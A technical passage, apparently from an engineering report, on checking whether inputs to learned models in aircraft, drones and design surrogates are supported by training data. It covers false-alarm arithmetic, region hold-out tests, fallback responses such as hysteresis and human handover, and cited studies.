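A false-exclusion rate of 1 per cent sounds low, but a system that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day. If all its inputs are supported, the check still raises 864 false alarms. Now suppose that a share π of the inputs are truly unsupported and that the check catches a share c of those. The share of alarms that are right is

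πc / (πc + (1 − π)ε).

With π = 0.5 per cent, c = 90 per cent and ε = 1 per cent, this is 31 per cent. The table shows this case and three others for one day. The catch rates are assumptions, chosen so that a stricter limit on false alarms also means catching fewer unsupported inputs.

| Truly unsupported | False-exclusion rate | Share caught | False alarms | Caught | Missed | Alarms that are right |
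|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 90% | 860 | 389 | 43 | 31% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 70% | 86 | 302 | 130 | 78% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 97% | 4,298 | 419 | 13 | 9% |
| 0.05% | 1% | 90% | 864 | 39 | 4 | 4% |

In the first case, spending one minute on each alarm would take a person about 21 hours a day. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which people stop trusting a system that raises too many false alarms. In the last case, the check has the same error rates as in the first, but only one alarm in 23 is right because unsupported inputs are ten times rarer. An engineer therefore cannot judge a check by its error rates alone and needs at least a rough estimate of π.

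These totals do not show how the alarms are spread over the day. Neighbouring inputs are similar, so 864 rejections might come as six episodes of 144 seconds each, which would burden an operator much less than 864 separate interruptions. The totals also depend on how many decisions the model makes. At a rate of 1 per cent, a helicopter that estimates its weight once per takeoff and makes ten takeoffs a day would have one false rejection every ten days on average.

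When inputs arrive in a batch, such as a list of candidate designs, engineers can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the share of alarms that are false. They choose q, the acceptable average share, and sort the p-values of the m inputs from lowest to highest. They then find the largest j for which the j-th p-value is at most jq/m, and flag the inputs with the j lowest p-values. Hennhöfer and colleagues applied the procedure to a public space shuttle dataset, using an isolation forest, 1,000 calibration records and q = 20 per cent. It found 99 per cent of the true anomalies, and 18 per cent of the flagged records were false alarms.

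The procedure suits a live check less well. With 1,000 calibration records, no p-value can be lower than 1/1,001. In a batch of 86,400 inputs with q = 20 per cent, at least 432 inputs would have to share that lowest value before the procedure flagged any of them, so a single strange input would go unnoticed. A live system also has to accept or flag each input before the rest of the batch arrives. Versions for sequential data exist, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that they flag inputs less readily.

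### A test in materials science

Chemists define a model's applicability domain as the compounds that resemble its training compounds and for which its predictions are reliable. Most of their methods measure only the resemblance. Materials scientists have also tried to use prediction errors to map where a model is reliable. Schultz and colleagues review several such attempts, including one that encloses low-error points in a convex hull and one that can find only a single connected region. Their own study tests whether resemblance, measured by kernel density, predicts reliability.

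They used four materials datasets: the energy that an impurity atom needs to diffuse through a metal (408 records), the embrittlement of reactor steels under radiation (2,049), the strength of steel alloys (312) and the critical temperature of superconductors (6,252). A fifth dataset came from a known formula with five inputs. They trained four kinds of ensemble on each dataset. An ensemble is a group of models, each trained on a different random resample of the data. The four kinds were made up of decision trees (a random forest), neural networks, support vector regressors and linear regressions.

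To get test records unlike the training data, they grouped each dataset into two or three clusters, left out one cluster at a time and trained on the others. They resampled within the clusters to get more test cases and added random splits to include records similar to the training data. For each test record, they computed the prediction error and their density-based dissimilarity score.

No one can observe directly whether a record is in a model's domain, so they tried four definitions:

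- **Chemistry.** An expert judges whether the material is of the same kind as the training materials. For a model trained on steels, alloys based on copper or aluminium are out of domain.
- **Single errors.** A prediction is in domain if its absolute error is smaller than the mean absolute deviation of the training outputs, which is the typical error of always predicting their average.
- **Grouped errors.** The test records go into ten bins by dissimilarity, and a bin is in domain if its root-mean-square error is smaller than the standard deviation of the training outputs.
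- **Quality of uncertainty.** Dividing each error by the model's own estimate of its uncertainty should give values that follow a standard normal distribution. A bin is in domain if its distribution is closer to this ideal than that of a simple baseline, which always predicts the average and gives the standard deviation of the training outputs as its uncertainty.

They then chose the dissimilarity threshold with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The table gives the lowest and highest F1 among the four kinds of model. The chemistry labels don't depend on the model, so the range for superconductors covers three families of material instead. The "gain" is the area under the precision-recall curve minus the area for accepting everything.

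| Dataset | Chemistry, F1 | Single errors, F1 | Single errors, gain | Grouped errors, F1 | Uncertainty, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.71 | 0.86–0.93 | 0.34–0.48 | 1.00 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Reactor steels | 1.00 | 0.81–0.89 | 0.15–0.26 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.73–1.00 |
| Steel strength | 0.99 | 0.66–0.78 | 0.13–0.25 | 0.91–1.00 | 0.36–1.00 |
| Superconductors | 0.73–0.96 | 0.65–0.77 | 0.08–0.19 | 0.76–1.00 | 0.57–1.00 |
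| Known formula | None | 0.89–0.95 | 0.21–0.34 | 1.00 | 0.00–1.00 |

All the gains are positive, so density was informative about individual errors in every case. But the F1 values make the results look stronger than they are. If half of the predictions are in domain, accepting everything gives an F1 of 0.67. In seven of the 20 combinations of dataset and model, the chosen threshold accepted everything, so recall was 1.00 and precision equalled the share of in-domain predictions in the whole test set. Three of these seven were on the superconductor dataset. The best results were on the diffusion dataset. With a random forest, 96 per cent of accepted predictions were in domain, and the check rejected 11 per cent of the in-domain predictions.

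The near-perfect results for grouped errors also call for some caution. They mean that average error rises with dissimilarity, which is useful, but each result is based on about ten bins. Schultz and colleagues binned the records by the same score they were testing, and they chose the threshold using the bins on which they reported its success. They acknowledge that this can lead to overfitting.

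For single errors, the best dissimilarity threshold was 0.99 or higher in all 20 combinations. A score of exactly 1 means that the nearest training record is at least one kernel width away. These thresholds therefore work much like a limit on the distance to the nearest neighbour, and finer differences in density contributed little.

Density was also better at finding useless predictions than very accurate ones. For the known formula and a random forest, Schultz and colleagues lowered the permitted error from the mean absolute deviation to a quarter of it. Precision stayed high, at 0.97, while recall fell from 0.86 to 0.73. At a hundredth of the deviation, precision dropped to 0.19. An engineer with a tight accuracy requirement should therefore repeat the test with that requirement, because a good result under a looser one may not hold.

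On the diffusion data with chemistry labels, a threshold strict enough for 95 per cent precision, meaning that 95 per cent of accepted materials were chemically familiar, would have accepted only 20 per cent of the familiar materials. Lanthanides, which the experts considered out of domain, scored as more familiar than expected.

Schultz and colleagues describe four ways in which the method can fail. They produced the first three deliberately.

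| Failure | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model has learned nothing | Shuffled the outputs among the inputs | Predictions were worse than the average at every density |
| The uncertainty estimates are poor | Left out the step that corrects their scale | No threshold separated good estimates from bad ones |
| The clusters are too similar | Spread the inputs evenly, without gaps | Leaving out a cluster gave no clearly unfamiliar test records |
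| There are too many features | Increased the number from 25 to as many as 1,000 | F1 was about 0.09 lower for the larger sets than for 25 or 50 features |

The third failure is in the test. If the omitted clusters are very close to the training data, the errors stay small, and an engineer could easily conclude that the model works everywhere.

### Dense but wrong, sparse but right

A support check is wrong about accuracy when it accepts an input in a dense region where the model is wrong, or rejects an input in a sparse region where the model would have been right.

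Noisy labels are a common cause of the first kind. If an instrument measures a steel's strength with a random error of 5 per cent, the predictions will differ from new measurements by about that much, however many records there are nearby. Random noise can average out over many records, so the model may be closer to the truth than these differences suggest. Averaging does not remove a constant error, such as that of an instrument that always reads 5 per cent too high.

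The relation between input and output can also change after training, as with the delivery drone's worn actuators. The density of the inputs may stay the same, so only comparing predictions with actual outcomes would reveal the error.

The second kind of mistake is common where the true relation is smooth. In *Machine Learning Surrogate Model for Accelerating InGaAs/GaAs Quantum Well Laser Design*, Verrinder and Markham (2026) trained a neural network to replace a slow simulator of semiconductor lasers. The network learned from 3,499 simulated designs, each described by 12 variables. A box with 12 dimensions has 4,096 corners, so there was less than one training design per corner. On 750 other designs from the same box, the mean error for the threshold current, at which the laser starts to emit, was still just 1.92 per cent. A strict density check would have rejected many of these accurate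 predictions.

The network was less accurate on the best designs. Verrinder and Markham used it to search a million designs for those with a low threshold current and low internal loss of light, then simulated the best 37. For these, the mean error for threshold current rose to 3.39 per cent, and the largest was 26.5 per cent. The mean error for internal loss rose from 1.65 to 3.19 per cent. Verrinder and Markham suggest that the best designs lie near the edge of the box, where fewer training designs surround them.

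Another possible explanation is that a search for the lowest predicted values favours designs for which the network's prediction is too low. The errors fit this, since the network underestimated both quantities on average, by 2.22 and 3.11 per cent. A support check would help with thin data at the edge but not with this selection effect, which can also occur in dense regions. Simulating the chosen designs before building anything, as Verrinder and Markham did, is the remedy for both.

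They also made one design's waveguide, the layer that confines the light, thicker than the 500-nanometre maximum in the training data. Just beyond that limit, the network predicted the wrong direction of change for internal loss. An ordinary range check would have flagged the thickness.

### Density and predictive uncertainty

Many models can estimate the uncertainty of their own predictions, so an engineer may wonder whether a support score is still necessary. The most common estimate is ensemble disagreement, the standard deviation of the predictions from an ensemble's members. Unlike density, it depends on what the models learned. It is often high near a sudden jump in the output, even where data are plentiful, and often low where data are sparse but the relation between inputs and output is simple.

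However, the members can agree and all be wrong. Each tree in a random forest predicts an average of training outputs, and its prediction stays constant beyond the last training record. If a forest had learned from the laser designs, its trees would predict nearly the same loss at a thickness of 1,000 nanometres as at 500, and they would disagree no more at 1,000. Disagreement also does not measure label noise. If m noisy records determine a prediction, the members differ by roughly σ/√m, where σ is the size of the noise. With 100 records, they differ by about a tenth of the error to expect against a new measurement. A model can also learn to predict σ, but it needs data from the region.

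| Situation | Support score | Ensemble disagreement | Predicted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels, dense data | Accepts | Low | High, if the model has learned it |
| Sudden jump in the output, dense data | Accepts | Often high | Sometimes high |
| Relation changed after training | Accepts | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Simple relation, sparse data | Rejects | Often low | Unreliable |
| Far from all the data | Rejects | High or low, depending on the model | Unreliable |

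Schultz and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates generally became less accurate as dissimilarity increased. With random forests, density separated bins with good estimates from bins with bad ones on all five datasets. Results with the other ensembles were mixed, and in two of the 20 combinations density did worse than accepting everything. These findings are a reason to apply the support score first and use the model's uncertainty only for inputs that pass. But the study did not reject the same number of predictions with each measure and compare the remaining errors, so it doesn't show that density is the better gate.

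Conformal methods can also put an interval around each prediction, with a guarantee that the intervals contain the true value for, say, 90 per cent of inputs. This guarantee is again an average. If a sparse region holds 5 per cent of the inputs, the intervals could contain the true value only half the time there and 92 per cent of the time elsewhere, and the average would still be about 90 per cent. A support check can warn the user about such a region, which the overall figure does not show.

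### Holding out whole regions

Randomly chosen test records come from the same regions as the training records, so they cannot show how well the model predicts where data are missing. A better test is to remove whole regions from the training data, as Schultz and colleagues did with clusters, and treat them as conditions that nobody recorded.

1. Write down the largest acceptable error, taken from the requirements of the system, before looking at any results.
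2. Divide the data into groups that belong together, such as flights, aircraft, airfields or chemical families. Where there are no natural groups, use clusters of similar inputs.
3. Choose the regions to remove. Some should be at the edge, such as all takeoffs from airfields above 8,000 feet, and some in the interior, such as those between 3,000 and 5,000 feet.
4. For each region, train the model and estimate the density without it. Calibrate the threshold on whole groups from the remaining data, and keep some other groups from there as ordinary test data.
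5. Compute the support score and the error for every record in the removed region and the ordinary test groups.
6. Repeat with ensemble disagreement as the gate, set to reject the same share of the ordinary records.

If the records from a removed region score about as high as the ordinary ones, the region was still familiar to the model, and the engineer should remove a larger one. Scaling and feature selection belong inside step 4, because choosing features with the full dataset leaks information about the removed region into the model.

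The results should give four figures for each region: the share of records that the check rejected, the share with unacceptable errors, the share of those errors that the check caught, and the share of acceptable predictions that it rejected. The first figure can replace the assumed catch rate in the alarm calculation. Averages over all regions can hide a serious failure, such as a check that catches every bad prediction at high airfields and none in hot weather.

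If the check accepts many predictions with unacceptable errors, the engineer can raise the threshold above its calibrated value, although this causes more false rejections. Raising it works only if the errors fall as the score rises. If they are just as large at high scores, the engineer needs better labels, another input parameter or a different model. An engineer who changes the threshold after seeing the results must test the new one on regions not used to choose it, because a threshold can fit a few regions by chance.

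The number of regions limits what the test can show, however many records each contains. If the check performs acceptably in all of 20 removed regions, it could still fail in as many as 14 per cent of similar regions, at 95 per cent confidence. To lower that figure to 5 per cent, engineers would need 59 regions without a failure. Both figures assume that the removed regions are a random sample of the gaps that the system will meet, which is hard to justify because engineers can remove only conditions that someone has recorded.

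After the test, engineers usually train the final model on the data from all the regions. Its density estimate includes records that the test versions lacked, so the engineers have to recalculate the threshold using calibration groups they have kept out of all training.

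## What an unsupported input should trigger

When an input fails the support check, the system needs an alternative to using the model's output. The right alternative depends partly on whether the input is still inside the engineering envelope, because the engineering limits and the support check protect against different dangers.

### Envelope alarms and support alarms

Outside the envelope, the equipment may be in danger. If the ship's engine from the earlier example settles at 60 revolutions per minute, its shaft vibrates dangerously, and the control system has to change the speed whether or not a learned model is running. Inside the envelope but outside the training-supported region, the equipment is in a permitted state, but the model lacks a basis for its output. For example, an aircraft rolling at Mach 0.2 from an airfield 1,000 feet below sea level is making an ordinary takeoff. The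 usual first step is to stop relying on the model's output while the takeoff continues, because braking hard in response to a support alarm could turn a safe takeoff into an overrun.

An envelope alarm is less urgent if the limit has no physical cause. A cargo aircraft taking off at Mach 0.45 breaks the component's limit but is in no danger. A support alarm becomes urgent if the machine depends on the model's output to stay safe, as when a camera model steers it. Engineers should therefore write down an action for each limit next to the reason for that limit.

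A model can also fail on an input that passes both checks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector that fails to learn a particular sign because of the training settings its developers chose. An image of that sign can pass both checks, so the system also needs checks on the model's output.

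Protective functions such as an engine's overspeed cut-off should work independently of all these checks. Dario and colleagues note that ODD monitoring does not focus on safety conditions as traditional safety monitoring does. The ODD and safety alarms should also have separate signals. A single validity flag, like the helicopter weight estimator's, is enough to stop other software from using the estimate, but it does not indicate whether the aircraft needs protection.

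### The order of checks

A fault at one stage can look like a different fault at a later stage, so the checks need a fixed order:

1. Sensor health. The measurements must be present, recent and consistent with each other.
2. Engineering envelope. The input must satisfy every range and every rule on combinations.
3. Training support. The support score must reach its threshold.
4. The model. It must run without errors and finish in time, since an estimate that arrives late describes a situation that has passed.
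5. Output range. The result must be physically possible and must not jump faster than the real quantity can change. An estimated helicopter weight below the empty weight, for instance, is certainly wrong.

The envelope check comes before the support check because its alarm may require protective action. Suppose an airspeed sensor fails during takeoff and reads zero. If the support check ran first, the system might record an unsupported takeoff, and engineers could later spend money collecting data for a condition that never occurred.

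The order determines which response takes priority, but a computer can run several checks at once. If a sensor fails, the remaining checks should keep running. When the altitude is missing, the system cannot determine whether the aircraft is inside the envelope. It should treat that as a separate condition with its own response, never as a pass.

### Requirements for each kind of data

Kaakai and colleagues map the kinds of data a component receives in operation to requirements and design options. They present the mapping as examples, so it is a starting list for a safety analysis. The table simplifies their mapping. "Failover" means an automatic switch to a backup.

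| Data met in operation | Requirement | Design options |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the model's domain, on particular inputs where the model is known to do badly | Determined by the safety analysis | Detect these inputs and fail over, or filter or replace them |
| Inside the model's domain, on new data in regions where the model does badly | The model must generalise to new nominal data | Detect the weak regions, monitor drift, switch to another function, or block or replace the output |
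| At the edges and feasible corners of the model's domain | The model must behave correctly | Monitor extreme values, protect the envelope and fail over |
| Outside the model's domain but inside the constituent's | The model must not receive the input, and the constituent must process it | Filter it in pre-processing, detect it in the surrounding subsystem, or switch to another function |
| Outside the constituent's domain | The constituent must not receive the input, and the subsystem must process it | Detect and filter it in the subsystem, or switch to a function without machine learning |
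| Novelties | Keep them out of the training data | Monitor the output range, and block or replace the output |
| Inliers | Keep them out of the training data | Compare measurements from dissimilar sensors |

An unsupported input's place in this table depends on how engineers defined the model's domain. If they used only ranges, the earlier reading of Mach 0.38 at 14,000 feet is inside the domain. The model may process it, and the design must account for possible poor performance. If they also included the support threshold, the same reading is outside the domain, and the model must not receive it. Including the threshold is better because it gives testers a requirement they can check for each input.

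Requiring that unsupported inputs never reach the model causes a problem for checks based on the model's internal features, which exist only after the model has received the input. Engineers can compute the features with a separate network, or write the requirement to forbid any use of the model's output instead.

### Choosing a response

The table lists the main responses. A system may combine several of them, for example by marking an output invalid and then switching to another function.

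| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the output invalid | The receiving function can work without it | The receiving function ignores the mark |
| Switch to a non-learned function | A conventional method exists and engineers have tested it in this condition | The output jumps at the moment of switching |
| Hold the last valid value for a limited time | The quantity changes slowly and the gap should be short | Users mistake an old value for a current one |
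| Run a high-fidelity solver | The decision can wait for the result | The solver has limits of validity too |
| Ask a person | The person has time to understand the situation and act | The person is distracted or has no better information |
| Restrict operation | A lower speed or load reduces the possible harm | The restricted condition may also be unsupported |
| Move to a safe state | Safety depends on the output and nothing else can supply it | The machine can no longer reach the safe state |
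| Continue with wider margins and a record | An error would do little harm, or someone will check the result before acting on it | Nobody has tested whether the margins are wide enough |

The response to an unsupported input should depend first on the time to harm, which is how long the system can go without a good output before something bad happens. A response that takes longer is useless, however accurate it is. If the system keeps using its last good output, that value stays usable for roughly the error that can still be tolerated divided by the fastest rate at which the true value can change. For example, if a helicopter burns 5 kilograms of fuel a minute and the systems that use its weight can tolerate another 30 kilograms of error, the last weight estimate stays usable for six minutes. Unloading cargo makes the estimate wrong immediately, so unloading has to cancel the hold.

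The right response also depends on what caused the alarm. Hodge and colleagues suggest that a vehicle may need to handle a blurred road sign differently from a type of sign it has never encountered. Blur may clear within a few frames, so a short hold is reasonable. An unknown sign will still be unknown in the next frame, so the vehicle needs a different response, such as slowing down.

A system should use its fallback more readily when the interruption does less harm. An extra simulation takes some computing time, while shutting down a chemical plant can lose a day's production and create hazards of its own. *HELIX-FNO* (Zhao, Wang and Yang, 2026) describes an intermediate case, a fast learned model proposed for a treatment plant where operators revise decisions every five minutes. When the members of an ensemble disagree, the system switches to a physical simulation that takes seconds to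 minutes per scenario. At one minute per scenario, a single computer could simulate only five before the next decision. Zhao and colleagues describe their results as illustrative simulations, so the proposal has not yet been shown to work in a real plant.

Finally, the fallback must be valid in the condition that triggered it. The helicopter already has such a fallback, the conventional weight sum with its pessimistic margin. This sum doesn't depend on whether the training data covered the takeoff, though it does require someone to have entered the correct payload.

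### Planning the fallback before the alarm

A machine can move to a safe state only if it can still reach one. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a controller that always keeps such a state within reach. The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which means it plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

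At every step, the controller makes two plans. The normal plan uses position estimates that a neural network derives from camera images. The fallback plan uses only measurements that stay reliable without the network, such as speed. It must end in a "recovery set" of states in which the machine can remain safe without the camera. A delivery drone that has landed in an empty field is in such a state.

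Both plans start with the same action, so if an alarm comes one step later, the drone is still on a path that the fallback plan covers. The calculation allows for every combination of wind and estimation error up to specified limits. The researchers prove that the drone stays within its safety constraints as long as the alarm comes no later than the first estimate outside those limits. In simulations where this proof did not strictly apply, they also triggered the fallback whenever the controller could find no valid pair of plans.

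The first simulations used a drone moving in a vertical plane, with an ideal monitor that detected every camera failure immediately. In one test, the drone had to cross a road, where landing was forbidden. The fallback-safe controller kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed down, and committed to crossing only when it found a plan that could reach the far side. Another controller flew normally and looked for a landing place only after the camera had failed. By then the drone could no longer avoid the road and crash-landed there. In a second test, the camera failed during a landing. The drone climbed away under the fallback-safe controller but crashed under one that assumed the camera always worked.

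The researchers also needed a realistic monitor, and they calibrated it on failures. This reverses the split-conformal method of the previous section, which uses ordinary inputs to limit false rejections. Let m be the number of calibration runs in which the network's error exceeded its limit. For each of these runs, they took the anomaly score at the first moment of excess, and they set the alarm threshold so that only about a share δ of these scores fell below it. For a new run from the same mix of conditions, the probability of missing a failure is then at most

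δ + 1/(m + 1).

If the mix of conditions changes, the bound weakens by an amount that depends on the change. The method gives a useful monitor only if m, the number of recorded failures, is greater than 1/r − 1, where r is the total risk allowed. A limit of 5 per cent requires at least 20 recorded failures, and a limit of 0.1 per cent requires at least 1,000.

They tested this monitor on an aircraft taxiing in X-Plane 11, a flight simulator with realistic images. The network estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. It was trained on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, but the test runs could include rain, snow or darkness. In 20 illustrative runs without a fallback, rain began after 20 seconds and the aircraft ran off the runway every time.

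The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line, and the controller could tolerate errors of up to 7 degrees in heading and 1.3 metres in position. The anomaly score was an autoencoder's error in reconstructing each image. The fallback was to brake to a stop. Sinha and colleagues used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing.

The rate of missed failures stayed below the bound at every setting tested. False alarms, meaning stops in runs where the network's error never exceeded its limit, were close to zero even with the risk limit at 5 per cent. With the risk limit at 10 per cent, no aircraft broke a safety constraint, and over 80 per cent of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

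These are good results from only 100 calibration runs, but the test and calibration runs came from the same simulated mix of weather. A 5 per cent chance of missing a failure would be far too high for most aircraft functions, and recording 1,000 failures is practical only in a simulator. The method provides no way to return to normal operation after an alarm. This is acceptable for a taxiing aircraft that has stopped, but would be awkward for a drone that landed because of a passing shadow.

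### A test in flight

DLR has tested ODD monitoring on a real unmanned aircraft. *Can Urban Air Mobility become reality?* (2023) describes how researchers developed a learned algorithm and made flights to collect training and validation data, although their main interest was the safety of such algorithms in aviation. They then extended an existing safe operation monitor to cover aspects of the ODD, to protect both the learned component and the whole flight.

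The algorithm detects people in images from the aircraft's camera, which could help the aircraft choose a landing area where nobody is in danger. The monitor described by Torens et al., at DLR's Institute of Flight Systems, has several parts that supervise different parameters of the operational domain and detect out-of-distribution inputs. DLR concludes from the flights that ODD monitoring can support the operation's performance and safety.

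Checking altitude and image familiarity separately lets the system respond to the condition that failed. If the altitude is outside the range in the training images, the aircraft can climb or descend. If the image is unfamiliar, changing altitude may not help, and the aircraft should treat the landing area as unchecked. While an alarm is active, the aircraft must not treat the landing area as clear just because the model detected no people.

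### Running a solver on uncertain designs

In design work, an unsupported input can usually wait for a better calculation. Fan, Bin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design*, searched for car shapes with less air resistance using a learned surrogate, a fast substitute for a simulator. The simulator solves the airflow equations, a method called computational fluid dynamics (CFD), and is too slow to test every candidate. The search must stay within a separate set of design rules, which act as the engineering envelope by limiting which parts of the car may change and by how much.

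The database had 450 simulated shapes, 150 each for a multi-purpose vehicle (MPV), an SUV and a sedan. Before a search starts, the software uses the surrogate's internal features to compare the new car with the database. It computes the distance to the nearest shape, the average distance to the five nearest, and the highest cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two feature vectors. The car counts as supported if it passes at least two of the three tests. The thresholds come from leaving out one database shape at a time and scoring it against the others.

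A different sedan failed all three tests. Without further training data, the surrogate's mean error on variants of this car was 14.88 per cent, larger than any drag reduction in the study. After Fan and colleagues simulated 150 variants and retrained the surrogate on 120 of them, its mean error on 15 variants kept for testing fell to 1.84 per cent.

The software also checks the best design from each search. It computes the design's Mahalanobis distance from the training shapes and finds the share of those shapes whose own distance is no greater. If the share is at most 0.6, it accepts the design without a simulation. Otherwise it runs the simulator, and accepts the design if the predicted and simulated drag differ by at most 2.5 per cent and the simulation shows an improvement. If either condition fails, it simulates more shapes nearby, updates the surrogate and restarts the search. For the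 study, the researchers also simulated the designs that the software had accepted without a simulation.

| Vehicle | Predicted drag coefficient | Simulated drag coefficient | Difference | Simulated reduction from the original shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPV | 0.2905 | 0.2875 | 1.04% | 10.52% |
| SUV, first search | 0.3389 | 0.3486 | 2.78% | 4.36% |
| SUV, after local simulations | 0.3397 | 0.3355 | 1.25% | 7.96% |
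| Sedan | 0.2966 | 0.2967 | 0.03% | 4.17% |
| New sedan, after retraining | 0.2599 | 0.2541 | 2.28% | 7.43% |

Only the SUV's first design required local simulations, and they improved both the car and the prediction. But one triggered case in a handful of searches is weak evidence about how often the check would miss a bad design.

The 0.6 threshold is very strict compared with the false-exclusion budgets of the previous section. About 40 per cent of the training shapes would exceed it. That rate would be far too high for a cockpit alarm, but it is reasonable here because the software checks only the final design of each search, and a false alarm requires only one simulation.

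The 2.5 per cent tolerance is harder to defend. For the SUV's first design, the surrogate predicted a drag reduction of 7.0 per cent and the simulation gave 4.4 per cent, so a 2.78 per cent error in the drag overstated the improvement by more than half. An error just inside the tolerance would have overstated it by nearly as much. An engineer looking for small improvements should set the tolerance as a fraction of the improvement.

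Fan and colleagues also tested the simulator, which is the fallback here. On a typical sedan, the drag value from the grid they used differed by 0.29 per cent from that of a finer grid, while a coarser grid was off by 2.01 per cent. The coarser grid's error could have taken up most of the 2.5 per cent tolerance, leaving little for the surrogate's own error.

### Rapid switching

If an input stays close to the support threshold, small fluctuations in the score can switch the system back and forth between the model and the fallback. Suppose the system takes one reading a second, the true score lies exactly at the threshold, and independent noise moves each reading above or below it with equal probability. The system will then switch about 1,800 times an hour. If the model and the fallback give slightly different outputs, the control signal will jump at each switch.

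The usual fix is hysteresis, a stricter condition for returning to the model than for leaving it. In the same example, suppose the system stops using the model when the score drops below the threshold and returns to it only when a reading is at least two standard deviations of the noise above the threshold. Only 2.3 per cent of readings are that high, so the number of returns falls from 900 an hour to about 78. Requiring five such readings in a row makes a return practically impossible until the underlying score improves.

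The system should still leave the model at the calibrated threshold and return to it only at a higher one. A lower exit threshold would also reduce switching, but the system would then use the model on inputs that engineers had classed as unsupported. Hysteresis keeps the system in the fallback for longer, so the calculated false-exclusion rate no longer gives the share of time without the model.

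Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, ask whether a brief exit from the domain might be tolerable, even if such exits are fairly frequent. The answer depends on how soon an exit could lead to harm. A monitor that waits for several low scores in a row ignores brief exits, but it also responds later to lasting ones.

### Late alarms

If a camera failure makes an aircraft taxiing along the centre line at 10 metres per second drift off at 7 degrees, it moves sideways at 1.2 metres per second and reaches the 6-metre limit in 4.9 seconds. Braking at 2 metres per second squared takes 5 seconds and carries it another 3 metres sideways, so the brakes must come on within 2.4 seconds of the start of the drift. A monitor that takes one reading a second and needs three low scores could use all of that time, and one that needs a 12-second recording would be far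 too slow.

The system must collect the data, compute the score, switch over and complete the fallback action before harm occurs. Engineers should measure the total time this takes on the real hardware, because testing a threshold on stored records doesn't show whether an alarm would come in time, only whether it would come at all.

Slow changes allow more time to respond but are harder to notice. Hodge and colleagues contrast a lighting failure around a warehouse robot with plant growth around an agricultural robot. The lighting failure needs a response within moments, whereas detecting the plant growth requires comparing scores over weeks.

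### Handing over to a person

Ryan and McDermid cite the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The driving system repeatedly changed its classification of her and lost information about her path each time. The design relied on a safety driver, who provided little protection because the driver was distracted and the system gave no warning.

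A prompt warning would not have guaranteed a safe handover, because the person has to look up, understand the situation and act before harm occurs. If there isn't enough time for that, the system needs to respond automatically first, such as by slowing down, and can involve the person afterwards.

People are also poor at predicting when a model will need help. Ryan and McDermid point out that operators of conventional machines understand the operating limits in much the same way as the designers, so they can recognise when a machine has exceeded them. A learned model may fail in conditions that operators don't expect, and conditions that are hard for people, such as fog or rain, may not be hard for the model. A pilot might therefore be alert in fog but relaxed on a clear day over a type of runway unfamiliar to the model. The alarm should name the unsupported condition and list the information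 that is still reliable, because "AI unavailable" gives the pilot almost nothing to act on.

### Fallbacks that fail for the same reason

A second neural network trained on the same images as the first is a poor fallback because it probably has the same gaps. A conventional function can also share a weakness with the model, for instance if both use the same faulty altimeter. A remote operator watching the same blurred video may do no better than the model.

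In the taxiing example, the fallback is to brake, which needs no camera. But on a real runway, the rain that spoils the camera image also makes the surface slippery and lengthens the stopping distance, so the controller's plan would have to assume wet-runway braking from the start.

Suppose a support alarm occurs on one flight in 100 and the fallback fails 1 per cent of the time in ordinary conditions. If the two were independent, both would happen on one flight in 10,000. If the conditions that cause the alarm also make the fallback fail half the time, both would happen on one flight in 200. Tests in ordinary conditions cannot reveal this difference, so engineers should test the fallback on the inputs that the support check rejects.

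### Whether to refuse every unsupported input

A rule that refuses every unsupported input is easy to state and test. Kaakai and colleagues take this approach when they require that the model receive no data from outside its domain. The main argument against the rule is that it discards good predictions, since a model can be accurate where data are sparse, as the laser model was. If much of the envelope is unsupported, as in the collision-avoidance tests, the system might also spend much of its time in a cruder fallback.

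A simple comparison shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the probability of an unacceptable error from the model, q the same probability for the fallback, H the harm from such an error, and C the cost of the interruption. Using the model has an expected cost of pH, and using the fallback costs qH + C. The model is the better choice if

p − q < C/H.

Suppose an interruption is a hundredth as bad as the harm, and the fallback fails once in 1,000 uses. The model is then preferable to the fallback only if p, its probability of causing the harm, is below 1.1 per cent. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 270 independent trials in the unsupported region without a failure. A region with that many records would probably be supported already.

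This is the strongest reason to refuse. Reporting an uncertainty doesn't solve the problem, because the model's uncertainty estimates tend to get worse as inputs differ more from the training data, as the materials study found. Tests that hold out whole regions give better, though indirect, evidence. If a model's errors are usually below 2 per cent but reached 6 per cent in the held-out regions, the margin for an unsupported input should be at least 6 per cent, whatever uncertainty the model reports.

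Allowing unsupported inputs is easiest to justify when something else checks the result before anyone acts on it. In the car study, predictions for unfamiliar shapes could guide the search, but a final design outside the accepted range still had to pass a simulation. Refusal is the safer default when the output directly controls a machine and a valid fallback exists.

The hardest cases have no valid fallback. An aircraft that relies on a camera to find the runway may be too low on fuel to try another airport, and a flagged position estimate with a wide error margin could be better than none. Engineers should decide before the system enters service whether the aircraft may use such an estimate and who can authorise it, because the crew will have no time to work out what the flag means.

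## Closing unsupported regions before release and in service

The larger the unsupported part of the envelope, the more the system depends on its fallback. Before release, engineers can measure this part and decide how to handle each region. After release, they can find gaps they missed by examining the inputs that the support check rejects.

### Volume and expected operation

One measure is the unsupported share of the envelope's volume:

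U_vol = volume(E outside S) / volume(E).

Engineers estimate the share of the envelope that fails the support check by drawing points evenly from the envelope and counting the failures. With 10,000 points, the estimate is usually within one percentage point of the true share, whatever the number of parameters. In the collision-avoidance tests, about half of the known domain failed the check.

The other measure is the unsupported share of expected operation, weighted by consequence:

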